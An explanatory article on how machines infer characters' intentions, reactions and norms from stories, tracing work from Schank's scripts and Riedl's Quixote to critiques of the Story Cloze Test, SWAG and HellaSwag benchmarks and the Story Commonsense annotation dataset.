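# Social commonsense in stories: how machines infer intentions, reactions and effects, and whether that lets them judge right and wrong

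## What does a reader infer that a story leaves unsaid?

Social commonsense is everyday knowledge of why people act, how they and others react, and what usually follows. People use it all day, and they rely on it heavily when they read, because storytellers leave much of it out to avoid being dull. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried since the 1970s to give computers the same knowledge. At first they wrote it into programs by hand. Later they paid large numbers of people to write it down, and they also trained neural networks on so much text that the networks learned a good deal of it unaided. Some researchers also hoped that a machine could learn a society's rules of conduct from its stories, as children partly do. A further question is whether social commonsense would let the machine judge what is right, or only predict what people will do, feel and say.

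Take a story of four sentences:

> Dana is sitting on a full bus. An old man with a cane gets on. Dana looks at him, then looks down at her phone. The other passengers stare at her.

Most readers conclude that Dana behaved badly, though the story contains no rule or word of blame. To reach that judgment, they have to infer much that the text leaves out. They suppose that Dana turned to her phone to avoid offering her seat. That is an *intention*, what a character wanted to bring about by an action. They suppose that the man finds it hard to stand on a moving bus, although the text mentions only a cane. They take the stares for disapproval and may imagine that the man feels slighted. These feelings are *reactions*, which are how a character, or someone else affected, feels after an event. An *effect* is what happens to a character or to others as a result of an event. In this story, the man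 may stay on his feet and fall when the bus brakes, or another passenger may get up for him.

The whole scene depends on a *norm*, a shared rule about what people should or should not do in a kind of situation. Here, the rule is that passengers who can stand should give up their seats to those who can't stand easily. A norm need not be part of any written code. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation as norms, though hardly anyone has seen them in writing.

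People may infer some things as they read a story and others only when somebody asks. In *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994), Graesser, Singer and Trabasso argued that readers make some of the possible inferences and skip others because they are searching for meaning. According to course notes on the theory from Vanderbilt University (2019), readers infer causes and a character's larger goals, since these explain the action, but not consequences. Whether readers infer consequences is still disputed.

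Readers seem to infer characters' feelings readily. Gernsbacher, Hallada and Robertson (1998), in *How Automatically Do Readers Infer Fictional Characters' Emotional States?*, give the example of a character who takes money from the store where his best friend works and later learns that the store has fired the friend. They propose that readers infer what he must feel without being told. Reading time is the common measure of such inferences, according to Diergarten and Nieding (2015). A reader who has already inferred guilt should take longer to read a later sentence that gives the man some other feeling. Some readers also infer goals quickly. In *Superordinate goal inferences*, an experiment from 1993, people who did well on comprehension questions responded faster to words drawn from a character's overall goal than to words drawn from a lesser one, with the difference appearing within 250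 milliseconds. People who did badly on the questions showed no reliable difference.

A reader of the bus story probably infers Dana's motive at once, but may not think of the old man's possible fall until a researcher asks about it. A collection made by asking people to write down every likely consequence will therefore include more than readers think of while reading.

### Why a new fact can cancel an inference

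If a fifth sentence says that Dana's left leg is broken and in a plaster cast, the inference about her intention no longer holds, since she probably kept her seat because she could not safely stand. The man still needs a seat, and the norm still applies, but it never covered passengers who are unable to stand. The other passengers' reaction depends on whether they can see the cast. If a long coat hides it, they will go on disapproving, and they will be wrong about her. A reader can therefore correctly predict their disapproval and still disagree with it.

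New information can overturn an inference about motive. This can't happen in deduction, where if A entails C, then A together with any further statement B also entails C. Let S be the four-sentence story, I the claim that Dana wanted to spare herself the trouble of standing, and L the broken leg. Then P(I | S) can be high while P(I | S and L) is low, without contradiction. Philosophers call such inferences defeasible. Many of them are also abductive. *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (Bhargava and Ng, 2022) describes abductive reasoning as finding the most likely explanation for a set of incomplete observations.

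Readers are more confident of some inferences than others, even about a single small event. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, imagine someone dropping a glass of water. The glass may shatter and the water will almost certainly spill. The person probably dropped it by accident, and will be angry, upset or embarrassed. A machine can hold such knowledge only as defaults, and it needs a way to drop a default when the story gives a reason to.

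### The argument that norm learning needs these inferences

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (2016) that computers will likely need human-level comprehension of narrative to learn values from stories, because "those values are rarely made explicit". In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), he and his colleague Brent Harrison hypothesized that if a machine could not only read stories but also understand them, it could learn the unstated values of the storytellers' culture.

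1. Stories show what characters do and how others receive it.
2. Stories seldom state the norm that the characters keep or break.
3. A learner therefore has to recover the norm from the conduct and its reception.
4. The same conduct and reception fit many norms, and only motives, reactions and consequences narrow the choice.
5. Stories leave many of those motives, reactions and consequences unsaid as well.
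6. So a machine must be able to infer them before it can learn norms from stories.

The claim that stories seldom state their norms is empirical, but its supporters offer it as an observation, without measurements. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) also make the claim, and explain that writers often assume readers already know the norms. *Story Shaping* (2023) makes the same point about details in general, which storytellers omit because they assume the hearer can reconstruct them. The claim about norms is surely right for most adult fiction. Fables with a moral attached are an exception, and a count over a sample of stories would show how large the exception is.

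A reader can see without a survey that a character's behavior and other people's reactions to it fit many norms. Based on the text alone, the passengers might be staring because nobody should use a phone on that bus. The man's need and the sign that Dana noticed it count against this reading.

Real learners face the same difficulty. In the MIT Press Reader's *How Stories Help Us Make Sense of the World*, a visitor to the Kri, a community in Laos, describes learning that their houses have rules about who sits where. He found out only when his host joked that sitting where he did made him a son-in-law. He may have made the same mistake many times before, among people too polite to mention it. A learner who took their silence for approval would have learned the wrong rule. People still manage to learn such rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, newcomers to a community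 have to recognise that a norm governs a behaviour and then infer what the norm is, and children do much of this without deliberate teaching. The evidence they get may be no more than body language.

How much stories leave unsaid about motives is also an empirical question, and the answer varies with the kind of story. Riedl points out that written stories can state characters' thoughts, which no bystander could observe. A novelist could report what Dana was thinking, so her motives may be easier to learn from a story than from watching her on the bus.

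The conclusion is harder to accept as it stands. The earlier steps show that the learner must get information about motives, reactions and consequences somehow, but not that a machine must work it out as a separate stage. The word "before" also looks doubtful, because a reader who already knows the rule about seats uses it to recognise the stares as disapproval. Inference often runs from norm to reaction as well as from reaction to norm, so the two kinds of knowledge may develop together. A few experiments have tested whether supplying the inferences makes a machine better at finding the norm.

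### From naive psychology to neural networks

Interest in these inferences began in psychology. In his 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, Fritz Heider described the "naive psychology" that ordinary people use to explain one another's conduct. He observed that they distinguish what a person can do from what the person tries to do, a distinction that Dana's broken leg illustrates.

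In the 1970s, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson set out to give computers something similar. Their central device was the script, a stored sequence of the usual events in a familiar situation. A program with a restaurant script could read that a man ordered fish and left a tip, and infer that he had eaten. When behavior followed no script, programs reasoned about goals. Robert Wilensky's 1978 method generated the plans an event might belong to and checked whether any of them served a known goal of the character. Schank and Abelson later argued in *Knowledge and Memory* that virtually all human knowledge rests on stories about past experience.

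James Meehan's program TALE-SPIN (1976) wrote stories. A sample that Fisher (2019) reproduces in lecture slides begins: "John Bear is somewhat hungry. John Bear wants to get some berries." The sample sounds odd because the program printed motives that a human author would have left the reader to infer.

Such programs worked only in small worlds that a programmer had described in advance. Riedl attributes this to a bottleneck in knowledge engineering, because nobody could write down enough. Cyc, a large commonsense database built by hand, was one attempt to do it anyway, and Open Mind Common Sense gathered its material over the Web. Learning from existing texts seemed likely to take less work, but those texts also leave things out. In Riedl's example, a news report of a bank robbery includes what made that robbery newsworthy and omits what all robberies share.

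Researchers can use crowdsourcing to collect the dull, typical stories that people would not otherwise tell. They divide the job into small tasks and give them over the internet to many people, usually for small payments. Riedl's system Scheherazade built a graph of the normal course of events from crowdsourced plots. *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) describes Quixote, a system that turned such stories into a reward signal for an artificial agent that learns by trial and error.

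Georgia Tech's press statement *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) gives the standard illustration, a robot sent to fetch a prescription as fast as possible. Robbing the pharmacy would be quickest, but an agent trained with Quixote earns reward for waiting in line and paying, as the people in the stories do. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl ran this modest demonstration in a simple grid environment called Pharmacy World, described in *Learning from Stories*, and Riedl called the technique a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning. The demonstration is also weak evidence for the argument above, because the crowd had supplied the ordinary steps of the errand and the agent could follow them without inferring why people queue.

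Neural networks then changed how machines acquired the missing knowledge. A *language model* is a neural network trained on text to predict missing or following words. In one common method, which Bhargava and Ng explain, a program hides some of the words in a sentence and the model predicts them. The hidden words are the right answers, so the model can train on enormous quantities of text without human labelling. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples of one task, and the examples can be few because the model already has general knowledge of language. Researchers also combined language models with collected knowledge, for instance by training them on ATOMIC, a large crowdsourced collection of if-then statements about social life.

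### What a score on such a test means

Researchers compare these models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items scored the same way. Storks and colleagues trace current language benchmarks that require outside knowledge to a series of challenges that began in 2005. Most benchmarks stayed fairly small until 2015, but some later ones have more than 100,000 items.

Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. They replaced the names with pronouns and asked models whether each sentence described normative behaviour, meaning behaviour that conforms to society's norms. The *gold answer*, which is the answer a benchmark counts as correct, came from the comic, so whatever Gallant did was normative. This material avoids the central difficulty of the prerequisite argument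 because the comic marks every act as proper or improper, which most stories do not.

Guessing at random between two labels is right half the time, so the *chance level* is 50%. BERT, an early language model, scored 61.4% without training on the comic. After fine-tuning on half of the sentences, it scored 90.8% on the other half. The *human baseline*, people's score on the same task, was 81.8% with 20 participants.

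BERT could have outperformed the participants without knowing more about good behaviour than they did. It had trained on nearly 700 of the comic's own labels, so it could have gained an advantage simply by learning which behaviour the comic's writers consider acceptable. The participants followed a survey procedure designed for other texts, which told them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, but rude behaviour on a bus may be wrong without surprising anyone.

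Gold answers that come from a crowd raise a different problem, because they can exclude the cases on which people disagree. To test whether the models' training carried over to other material, Frazier and colleagues used *Plotto*, a book of ready-made plot ideas from the 1920s. They removed its racist and misogynistic entries, which left 900. Five people then labelled each entry, and the researchers kept only the 555 on which at most one person dissented. The test therefore left out more than a third of the entries, those on which people disagreed most about what was normative.

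## What does choosing the right ending of a story test?

A simple way to check whether a machine has followed a story is to stop before the last sentence and have the machine choose between two endings, as the Story Cloze Test (2016) does. The answers are easy to score, and nobody has to label conduct as good or bad. Choosing well often requires knowing what a character wants or how someone feels, so the task looks like a test of social commonsense. In 2017, however, researchers found that a program could pick most of the test's right endings without reading the stories.

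### A collection of ordinary stories

In a cloze test, the reader fills a gap in a text. Before 2016, researchers who wanted programs to learn scripts commonly used the Narrative Cloze Test, which Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky introduced in 2008. The test gave a program a list of events involving one character, each reduced to a verb and the character's part in it, such as "X threw" or "told X", and the program had to guess the missing event. In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) complained that researchers had started to optimise their programs for the test itself. A program could score very well by always guessing "X said", because that event is so common. The short descriptions also left out most of what matters to a reader. For example, going to a homeless shelter and going to the beach were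 both reduced to "X went".

The researchers needed many stories about daily life to build a test made of whole sentences. Blogs contain plenty, but bloggers digress, which makes it hard for a program to pick out the events. So the researchers paid 932 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, an average of 26 cents a story. Each story had exactly five sentences and could be about anything. They accepted 49,255 stories and called the collection ROCStories. A later release roughly doubled it, and other researchers have since labelled characters' motives and emotions in some of the stories.

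The writers had to tell a realistic story with a clear beginning and end, in which something happens in between. They had to keep each sentence to 70 characters or fewer and could not use slang or quotations. Among the examples in the instructions, the researchers marked a story about a puppy who loses a basketball game to a kitten as unacceptable, but allowed the same story about Bill and Sam. In another example, a schoolgirl named Miley cheats in an exam and tries to hide it from her parents, who find out and ground her for a month. The researchers rejected a version mentioning that Miley lived in an apartment, since her home had no bearing on the events, and accepted one saying that she usually got good grades.

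Riedl hoped machines would learn norms from stories like Miley's. The story never states that cheating is wrong, but Miley hides what she did and her parents punish her. A machine would still have to work out whether they are punishing her for cheating, for hiding it or for both.

The stories are coherent. Mostafazadeh and colleagues shuffled the sentences of 50 randomly chosen stories and had five people put each one back in order. People restored the original order exactly in 82% of attempts, and in 95% for 50 stories by the most reliable writers. With few words like "first" or "then" to guide them, people relied partly on knowing, for instance, that someone loses a phone before searching for it, and partly on the habit of introducing characters at the start.

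### Four sentences and two endings

To make the test, the researchers removed the last sentence from 13,500 of the stories and paid a new group of people to write a right and a wrong ending for each story. Both endings had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone.

In one item, Karen's new college roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city. Karen happily agrees, and the show is thrilling. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate," so the reader has to predict Karen's reaction. In another item, the reader has to infer an intention. Tom takes his girlfriend of two years to a carnival, wins her stuffed bears and, at the Ferris wheel, gets down on one knee. In the right ending he asks her to marry him. In the wrong one he wipes mud off his boot, which would explain why he kneels but not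 the rest of the evening.

A third item is less clear-cut. Jim, who has no job, runs up a $10,000 debt on his first credit card and realises that he has been foolish. In the ending marked correct, he plans how to repay the debt. In the wrong one, he opens another credit card, which people in debt also do. His realisation makes the plan more likely, but the plan is also what readers think he ought to do. A machine could therefore get this item right by predicting what Jim would do or by judging what he should do, and its score would be the same either way.

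Mostafazadeh and colleagues then had three people rate each complete story for coherence on a scale from −1 to 1. They kept an item only if all three gave the version with the right ending a 1 and the version with the wrong ending a 0. This left 3,742 items, just over a quarter of the original number. People scored 100% on the test, which is unsurprising after such a selection. The gold answers come from cases on which people agree, as do the labels Frazier and colleagues kept for their plot entries.

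Programs did badly at first. Always choosing the first ending gave 51.3% on the test half of the items. Programs that counted shared words, or matched the emotional tone of the ending to that of the story, did about as well. A program built for the old Narrative Cloze Test scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The best program, a neural network trained on ROCStories to give a story and its ending similar numerical representations, reached only 58.5%. The researchers took this as a sign that shallow methods could not solve the test.

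### Finding the ending without the story

That conclusion was premature. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier without showing it the first four sentences of each story. It used the length of an ending, short sequences of letters, and sequences of up to five words in which labels such as "noun" or "verb" replaced most of the meaningful words. These features captured a lot about how a sentence was built but fairly little about what happened in it.

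When the classifier classified endings one at a time, it was right 64.5% of the time. On the actual test, where it had to choose the one right ending from each pair, it scored 72.4%. The best published system at the time scored only 2.3 points higher.

Earlier programs had missed these clues partly because of their training data. ROCStories contains only right endings, so it has no examples of wrong endings that people wrote on purpose. Schwartz and colleagues instead trained on the validation items, a part of the test that includes both kinds of ending and that researchers normally use to adjust their programs. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018) confirmed that the choice of training data matters. Their program scored 72.6% from the endings alone after training on the validation items. When they trained it on ROCStories, using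 endings from other stories as the wrong answers, it scored 60.8%.

A clue of this kind is an *annotation artifact*, a trace of how test items were written that lets a model find the answer without understanding the item. The same person wrote both endings of each pair, to guard against differences in personal style. But writing a sensible sentence that fails to complete a story is a less natural task than writing one that completes it. Wrong endings more often began with a name and used more negative words, such as "hates". Right endings had more adjectives, more often contained "and", and were slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words against 8.47.

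Schwartz and colleagues compare this to research on lying, since deceptive writing also tends to contain more negative words and fewer pronouns. They suggest that the writing task changes the writer's state of mind, though they say this needs further study. A simpler explanation may be enough for many items, because the easiest way to write a wrong ending for a happy story is to reverse the feeling. In an item that Srinivasan and colleagues reproduce, Bob spends a long weekend watching his favourite films with friends, and the wrong ending is that he stopped talking to them. A program that always chose the more pleasant ending would choose the right one in both Bob's story and Karen's.

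People can use such clues too. Srinivasan and colleagues report an experiment by Cai, Tu and Gimpel in which a person who had not seen the stories still told right endings from wrong ones 78% of the time.

Schwartz and colleagues also tried to measure what the story adds. They trained a language model on ROCStories and had it calculate how probable each ending was after the four sentences. Choosing the more probable ending gave only 55%, because some sentences are likely to turn up after almost any story. So they divided by the probability of the ending on its own:

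score = P(ending | story) / P(ending)

An ending's score is its probability given the story divided by its probability without the story, so an ending scores high if the story makes it much more likely. This raised accuracy to 67.7%. The division discounts whatever makes a sentence common in general, so the 67.7% is probably better evidence of following a story than the style classifier's higher score. Combining the two methods gave 75.2%, a record at the time and 2.8 points above style alone.

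Srinivasan and colleagues' program scored 76.5% when given only the fourth sentence and the ending, but 71.6% when given the whole story and the ending. The researchers could not explain the difference. Perhaps the people who wrote the endings had concentrated on the fourth sentence.

A program that scores 76% may still be using the story, but its score has to be compared with what the same kind of program achieves when it sees only the endings, not with the 50% that guessing would give.

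Better instructions for writers can reduce the bias. COPA, an older test in which a program chooses the likelier cause or effect of an event, required its writers to be as brief as possible and avoid names and slang. The style classifier scored only 53.2% there, although COPA is also much smaller, so the classifier had less to learn from. In 2018, some of the Story Cloze Test's creators collected a revised version with a new procedure for writing the endings. The new procedure removed some of the bias, and the program that had scored highest on the original items did worse on the new ones.

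### Letting a classifier choose the wrong answers

Another remedy is to let a machine write the wrong endings and to throw away those that are easy to spot. In *adversarial filtering*, researchers choose wrong answers by keeping those that a trained classifier fails to tell from the right one. Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 with a benchmark called SWAG. It works roughly as follows:

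1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each item. A few go into the item and the rest are spares.
2. The researchers split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part.
3. They train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the held-out part, they replace the wrong endings that the classifier easily rejects with spares that it finds more convincing.
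5. They make a new split, train a new classifier and repeat, until a new classifier does little better than chance.

Suppose there are 100 items, each with one real ending, three wrong ones and 20 spares. (All the numbers and endings here are invented.) The researchers train a classifier on 80 items and test it on the other 20. It picks the real ending in 15, when guessing would give 5. One of the 20 is the story of Dana on the bus, which now stops after "An old man with a cane gets on. Dana". The classifier scores each ending by estimating the probability that a person wrote it.

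| Ending | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| looks at him, then looks down at her phone (real) | 0.80 | stays |
| gets the bus off the bus | 0.05 | makes way for "waves to the driver and sits on him" (0.70) |
| is a cane in the window | 0.10 | makes way for "stands up and offers him her seat" (0.85) |
| opens the door and drives away | 0.65 | stays |

The classifier now wrongly picks the offer of the seat. Similar replacements across the 20 items might reduce its right answers from 15 to 6. This drop alone means little, because the researchers chose the new endings to fool this classifier. A new classifier trained on a different 80 items might still get 13 of the 20 right by using a different pattern. After many rounds, even a new classifier might find only 5 or 6 real endings, and the filtering would stop.

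The table lists the offer of the seat as a wrong answer, although it continues the story at least as well as the real ending. A classifier can reject an ending only by its appearance, so some endings get through because they are perfectly good. People have to check the results and remove these. If this one stayed in, the answer marked correct would be the ruder of two plausible acts, and a model that expected Dana to behave well would be marked wrong.

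Filtering also removes only the clues that the chosen classifier can find. If somebody builds a more capable one, it may find others.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

This happened to SWAG almost at once. In one of its items, someone is lifting a piñata, and the program has to choose what the piñata does next. The right answer is that it "falls on the ground". The alternatives are "drops from the swings", "bounces bigger than a third" and "slumps across his shoulder back". The right endings come from existing texts, and an older kind of neural language model generated the wrong ones.

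BERT appeared in the same year as SWAG. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) reports that it scored 80.9% on SWAG after fine-tuning, where guessing gives 25%. When Trichelair and colleagues removed the opening of every item and fine-tuned BERT on the four endings alone, it still scored 70.0%. They found repeated words and other signs of machine writing in the wrong answers, despite the filtering. However, they took the gain of almost 11 points from reading the opening as a sign of some understanding.

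In 2019 Zellers and colleagues tried again with HellaSwag. A stronger language model, the original GPT, wrote the wrong endings, and people checked the items after the filtering. People got about 95% of them right, while the best models of the time got less than half. The benchmark became very widely used, including in Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard, which thousands of people consulted when choosing a model.

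Little of HellaSwag concerns social life, though it is often described as a test of commonsense. About a third of the 10,042 items in its validation set come from captions for videos of activities, and the rest come from WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. A typical item is about a man on a roof, an athlete doing the triple jump or a woman at a barbell. A model needs to know what people do next in an activity, but seldom why someone took offence or what a friend will think. Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a model could understand why the passengers are staring at Dana.

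### Faults in the items

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to inspect every item in HellaSwag's validation set. It marked 40% of the openings as ungrammatical, including nearly all of those from video captions. It rated at least one other answer as good as the gold answer in 21% of the items. It disagreed with the gold answer in about 4% of items and rated every answer implausible in about 4%.

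The item about the man on the roof has two good answers. The one marked correct is that he "starts pulling up roofing on a roof", but another option, "ripping level tiles off", also describes what a man removing a roof would do.

These percentages depend on how strict the inspector is. Claude found at least one fault in 95.1% of the items, whereas Edwin Chen, in an earlier review of 300 items, estimated that 36% contained errors. Claude also found nonsense among the wrong answers of 85% of the items, but we should expect some nonsense in wrong answers. The many items with several good answers are a more serious problem, because a model then loses points for a sensible choice.

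Chizhov and colleagues also gave ten models the answers without the opening. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. When meaningless "Lorem ipsum" text replaced the opening, the eight smaller models kept between 55% and 71% of their choices. The clues in the answers may be quite simple, such as length. One small model, Llama 3.2 1B, was right 72% of the time when the answer marked correct was the longest and 59% of the time when it was not.

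The 68% is easy to misread, because a model that can pick the best ending without the opening will normally pick the same one after reading it. It is more useful to compare the model's accuracy with and without the opening. For Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model, the accuracy calculated from the published figures is 84% with the opening and 62% without it. The same comparison is possible for the other two benchmarks.

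| Benchmark and model | With the story or situation | Endings only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze Test, program of Srinivasan and colleagues | 76.5% (last sentence only) | 72.6% | 50% |
| SWAG, BERT | 80.9% | 70.0% | 25% |
| HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 62% | 25% |

In the Story Cloze Test, the endings alone account for about 85% of the program's gain over guessing. The share is about 80% for SWAG and about 63% for HellaSwag, so even in HellaSwag a model given only the endings could get most of the gain. The models differ too much for a strict comparison, but the later benchmarks seem to depend more on the text before the ending.

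Chizhov and colleagues removed faulty items, items whose answers differed too much in length, and items that at least seven of the ten models had solved without the opening. They published the remaining 1,525 items, 15% of the original set, as GoldenSwag. The larger models did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the smaller ones did worse. Without the openings, the smaller models scored below chance, as one might expect, since the researchers had used these same models to decide which items to remove. GoldenSwag is a cleaner test than the original but no more social, since 98% of it comes from WikiHow.

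### The same knowledge in another form

Removing bad items does not show whether a model can use its knowledge when the question changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HellaSwag-Pro*, took 1,600 items, some from HellaSwag and some from a Chinese counterpart that they had made, and rewrote each in seven ways. In the original of one item, a woman walks up to a barbell, bends down and grabs it, and the model has to choose what she does next. The right answer is that she lifts it over her head. The researchers then did the following:

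- reworded the item without changing its meaning;
- gave the ending and asked for the situation that led to it;
- asked why she lifted the barbell;
- shuffled the sentences and asked for the right order;
- changed the situation so that a different answer became right;
- asked what she will *not* do;
- had her remember that she forgot her gloves and postpone the exercise, so that "none of the above" became right.

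The language model Qwen-Max drafted the new versions, and people checked them. Li and colleagues then tested 41 models. The table shows accuracy in English for people and for four of the strongest models.

| | Original items | Rewritten items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 87.6% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.8% | 60.7% |

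The figures for GPT-4o imply that in about a quarter of cases it answered the original correctly but failed the rewritten version. People's scores did not fall. Li and colleagues conclude that the models do not truly understand the commonsense knowledge behind the questions.

The loss is too uneven to support that conclusion. The models had little trouble with rewording, putting sentences in order, or saying why the woman lifted the barbell. That last task requires identifying an intention, so it is the closest to social commonsense. For almost all the models, more than half of the loss came from the negated items and those with a changed situation.

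In the published example of a negated item, the text stops after "The lady will not", and the answer marked correct is "swings and lands in her arms". Hardly anyone would write that sentence. People usually mention what somebody will not do when a reader might have expected it, so training on ordinary text could lead a model to prefer an answer about lifting the weight. Average accuracy on the negated items was 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models were consistently choosing other answers. They may have overlooked the word "not" or followed normal usage. The published example of a changed situation has a similar flaw. The woman decides not to lift the barbell after all, and the answer marked correct is again "swings and lands in her arms", which makes no more sense than before.

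The high human scores suggest either that most items are clearer than these or that people quickly guess what the question-setters want. Either way, the models failed where people succeeded, but their failure may have had more to do with interpreting an awkward question than with knowledge of how people behave. Their scores depended on how the questions were asked. Seven open models from Western developers averaged 41% on the rewritten English items when they chose the most probable answer, and 60% when they first saw three worked examples and reasoned in steps.

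### Where newer models stand

The original HellaSwag is now close to useless for comparing strong models. In tests by Chizhov and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B, a 2024 model, scored 92% when it could see all four answers together, only about three points below people. OLMo 2 32B, an open model from 2025, scored 87%. The last few points are hard to interpret because a model could reach 100% only by also agreeing with the faulty gold answers. On the items where Claude had found every answer implausible, Qwen still chose the gold answer 83% of the time. It may have picked the least bad option or recognised which of the four bad sentences a person wrote.

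HellaSwag-Pro left more room for improvement, but Li and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. The drop they measured in GPT-4o may not hold for 2026 models. A new run would need to report results on the negated items separately and compare the models' answers with those of people seeing the questions for the first time.

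## How are characters' motives and emotions labelled?

A program can pick the right ending for a story without understanding the characters. A more direct test is to have the program identify what each character wants and feels at every step, but people first have to write down the answers. *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2018) describes Story Commonsense, a dataset of such answers for 15,000 of the five-sentence ROCStories.

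### Three lists of labels

The annotators used two lists to label motives. The first comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed in 1943 that human needs form a hierarchy and that people turn to higher needs once they have met the lower ones. In the dataset, these needs are labelled, from lowest to highest, physiological needs, stability, love, esteem and spiritual growth.

The second list has 19 narrower motives, such as food, rest, family, curiosity, status and honour. Rashkin and colleagues took it from the work of another psychologist, Steven Reiss, and placed each motive under one of Maslow's needs. An annotator who has chosen physiological needs can then say whether the character wants food or rest without searching a long list of abstract words. Neither Maslow nor Reiss proposed this arrangement. Reiss's theory also has 16 desires, including vengeance, which the dataset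 leaves out.

The annotators labelled emotions using the eight basic ones in Robert Plutchik's "wheel of emotions": joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. The researchers chose these largely because earlier work on emotion in text had used them. The list leaves out guilt, shame and gratitude.

The annotators also explained each motive and emotion in their own words. Rashkin and colleagues wanted models that could describe a character's state to ordinary users, who would learn little from a label like "esteem". They also wanted examples that would help a model learn how free text matches the labels, for instance that "to spend time with her son" belongs under love.

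The free text is probably more useful than the label for studying norms. In the example of Dana on the bus, an annotator might write "to avoid offering her seat" and choose the label "rest". If Dana has a broken leg, the annotator might write "because she can't stand safely" and choose "rest" again. The label is reasonable in both cases, but it doesn't record the difference in motive that determines whether she behaved badly.

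### From a sentence to a label

Rashkin and colleagues divided the labelling into small tasks on Mechanical Turk, because untrained workers would find it hard to label a whole story at once. In their example story, the narrator's cousin comes to stay and turns out to be a slob.

1. **Find the characters.** Workers list the characters and mark the sentences that mention each one. The cousin appears in all five sentences, but the narrator only in the first, fourth and fifth.
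2. **Find the intentional actions.** Four workers decide whether a character does anything on purpose in a sentence that mentions them. Two votes are enough. In the second sentence the cousin does nothing on purpose, so nobody has to supply a motive. Tripping or feeling sad would not count either.
3. **Find who is affected.** Four workers consider every character in every sentence, whether or not the sentence mentions that character. Again, two votes are enough.
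4. **Label the motive.** Three workers read the sentence and those before it, write down what causes the behaviour, and choose labels. One wrote that the narrator wanted "to have company" in the first sentence, then chose love and, under it, family.
5. **Label the emotion.** Three workers write down up to three feelings that the character will have just after the event, then rate how well each of Plutchik's emotions fits. One wrote that the cousin's slovenliness would leave the narrator "annoyed", and chose sadness, disgust and anger.

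The narrator is given this last reaction for a sentence that does not mention them, which is possible because the third task, unlike the second, covers every sentence. (The paper places the reaction in the first sentence, which must be a slip, since the narrator appears there.) In another story a music instructor throws a chair, and the players are labelled "afraid" although the sentence does not mention them. A machine that tracked only the people named in each sentence would miss such reactions, as well as what the other passengers think when Dana looks away, before the story mentions their stares.

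The workers see only the story so far, so their labels record what a reader would infer at that point. If a later sentence reveals Dana's plaster cast, the earlier motive label stays the same.

The collection contains about 300,000 annotations for more than 150,000 pairs of a character and a sentence. Of these pairs, about 56,000 have a motive and 105,000 have an emotional reaction. Choosing labels cost about $4 a story, compared with $1 for free text alone, so only 5,000 stories have labels from the three lists. The other 10,000, set aside for training, have only explanations in the workers' own words.

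### Why the annotators seem both to agree and to disagree

To measure agreement, Rashkin and colleagues treated each label as a yes-or-no question and compared the workers' answers in pairs. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figures below are for the 2,500 development stories, which make up half of the labelled stories.

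| Labels | Percent agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow | 77% | 0.30 |
| Reiss | 91% | 0.24 |
| Plutchik | 71% | 0.32 |

The Reiss labels have the highest percent agreement and the lowest alpha. To see how that can happen, suppose that two annotators read the same 100 sentences and say whether curiosity is the character's motive. (These numbers are invented.) Each answers yes six times, but they coincide on only two sentences. They therefore disagree on eight sentences and agree on 92, nearly always because both said no. Two people who each scattered six yeses at random would disagree on about 11 sentences. Alpha compares the two rates of disagreement:

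alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 8/11.3 ≈ 0.29

Agreement of 92% is compatible with an alpha of 0.29 because both annotators saw curiosity in only two of the ten sentences where at least one did. Any one of the 19 Reiss motives is usually absent, so most of the 91% agreement comes from people agreeing that a motive is absent.

Rashkin and colleagues warn that alpha has its own faults here. It treats joy against trust as just as great a disagreement as joy against anger, and workers could choose several labels for the same case. In the researchers' count of confused labels, most of the confusion about motives was between labels under the same Maslow need. Other confused motives were close in meaning, such as serenity and rest. For emotions, workers mixed up joy with trust, or anger with disgust and sadness. This suggests that workers usually had a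 similar idea of what was going on, even when they labelled it differently.

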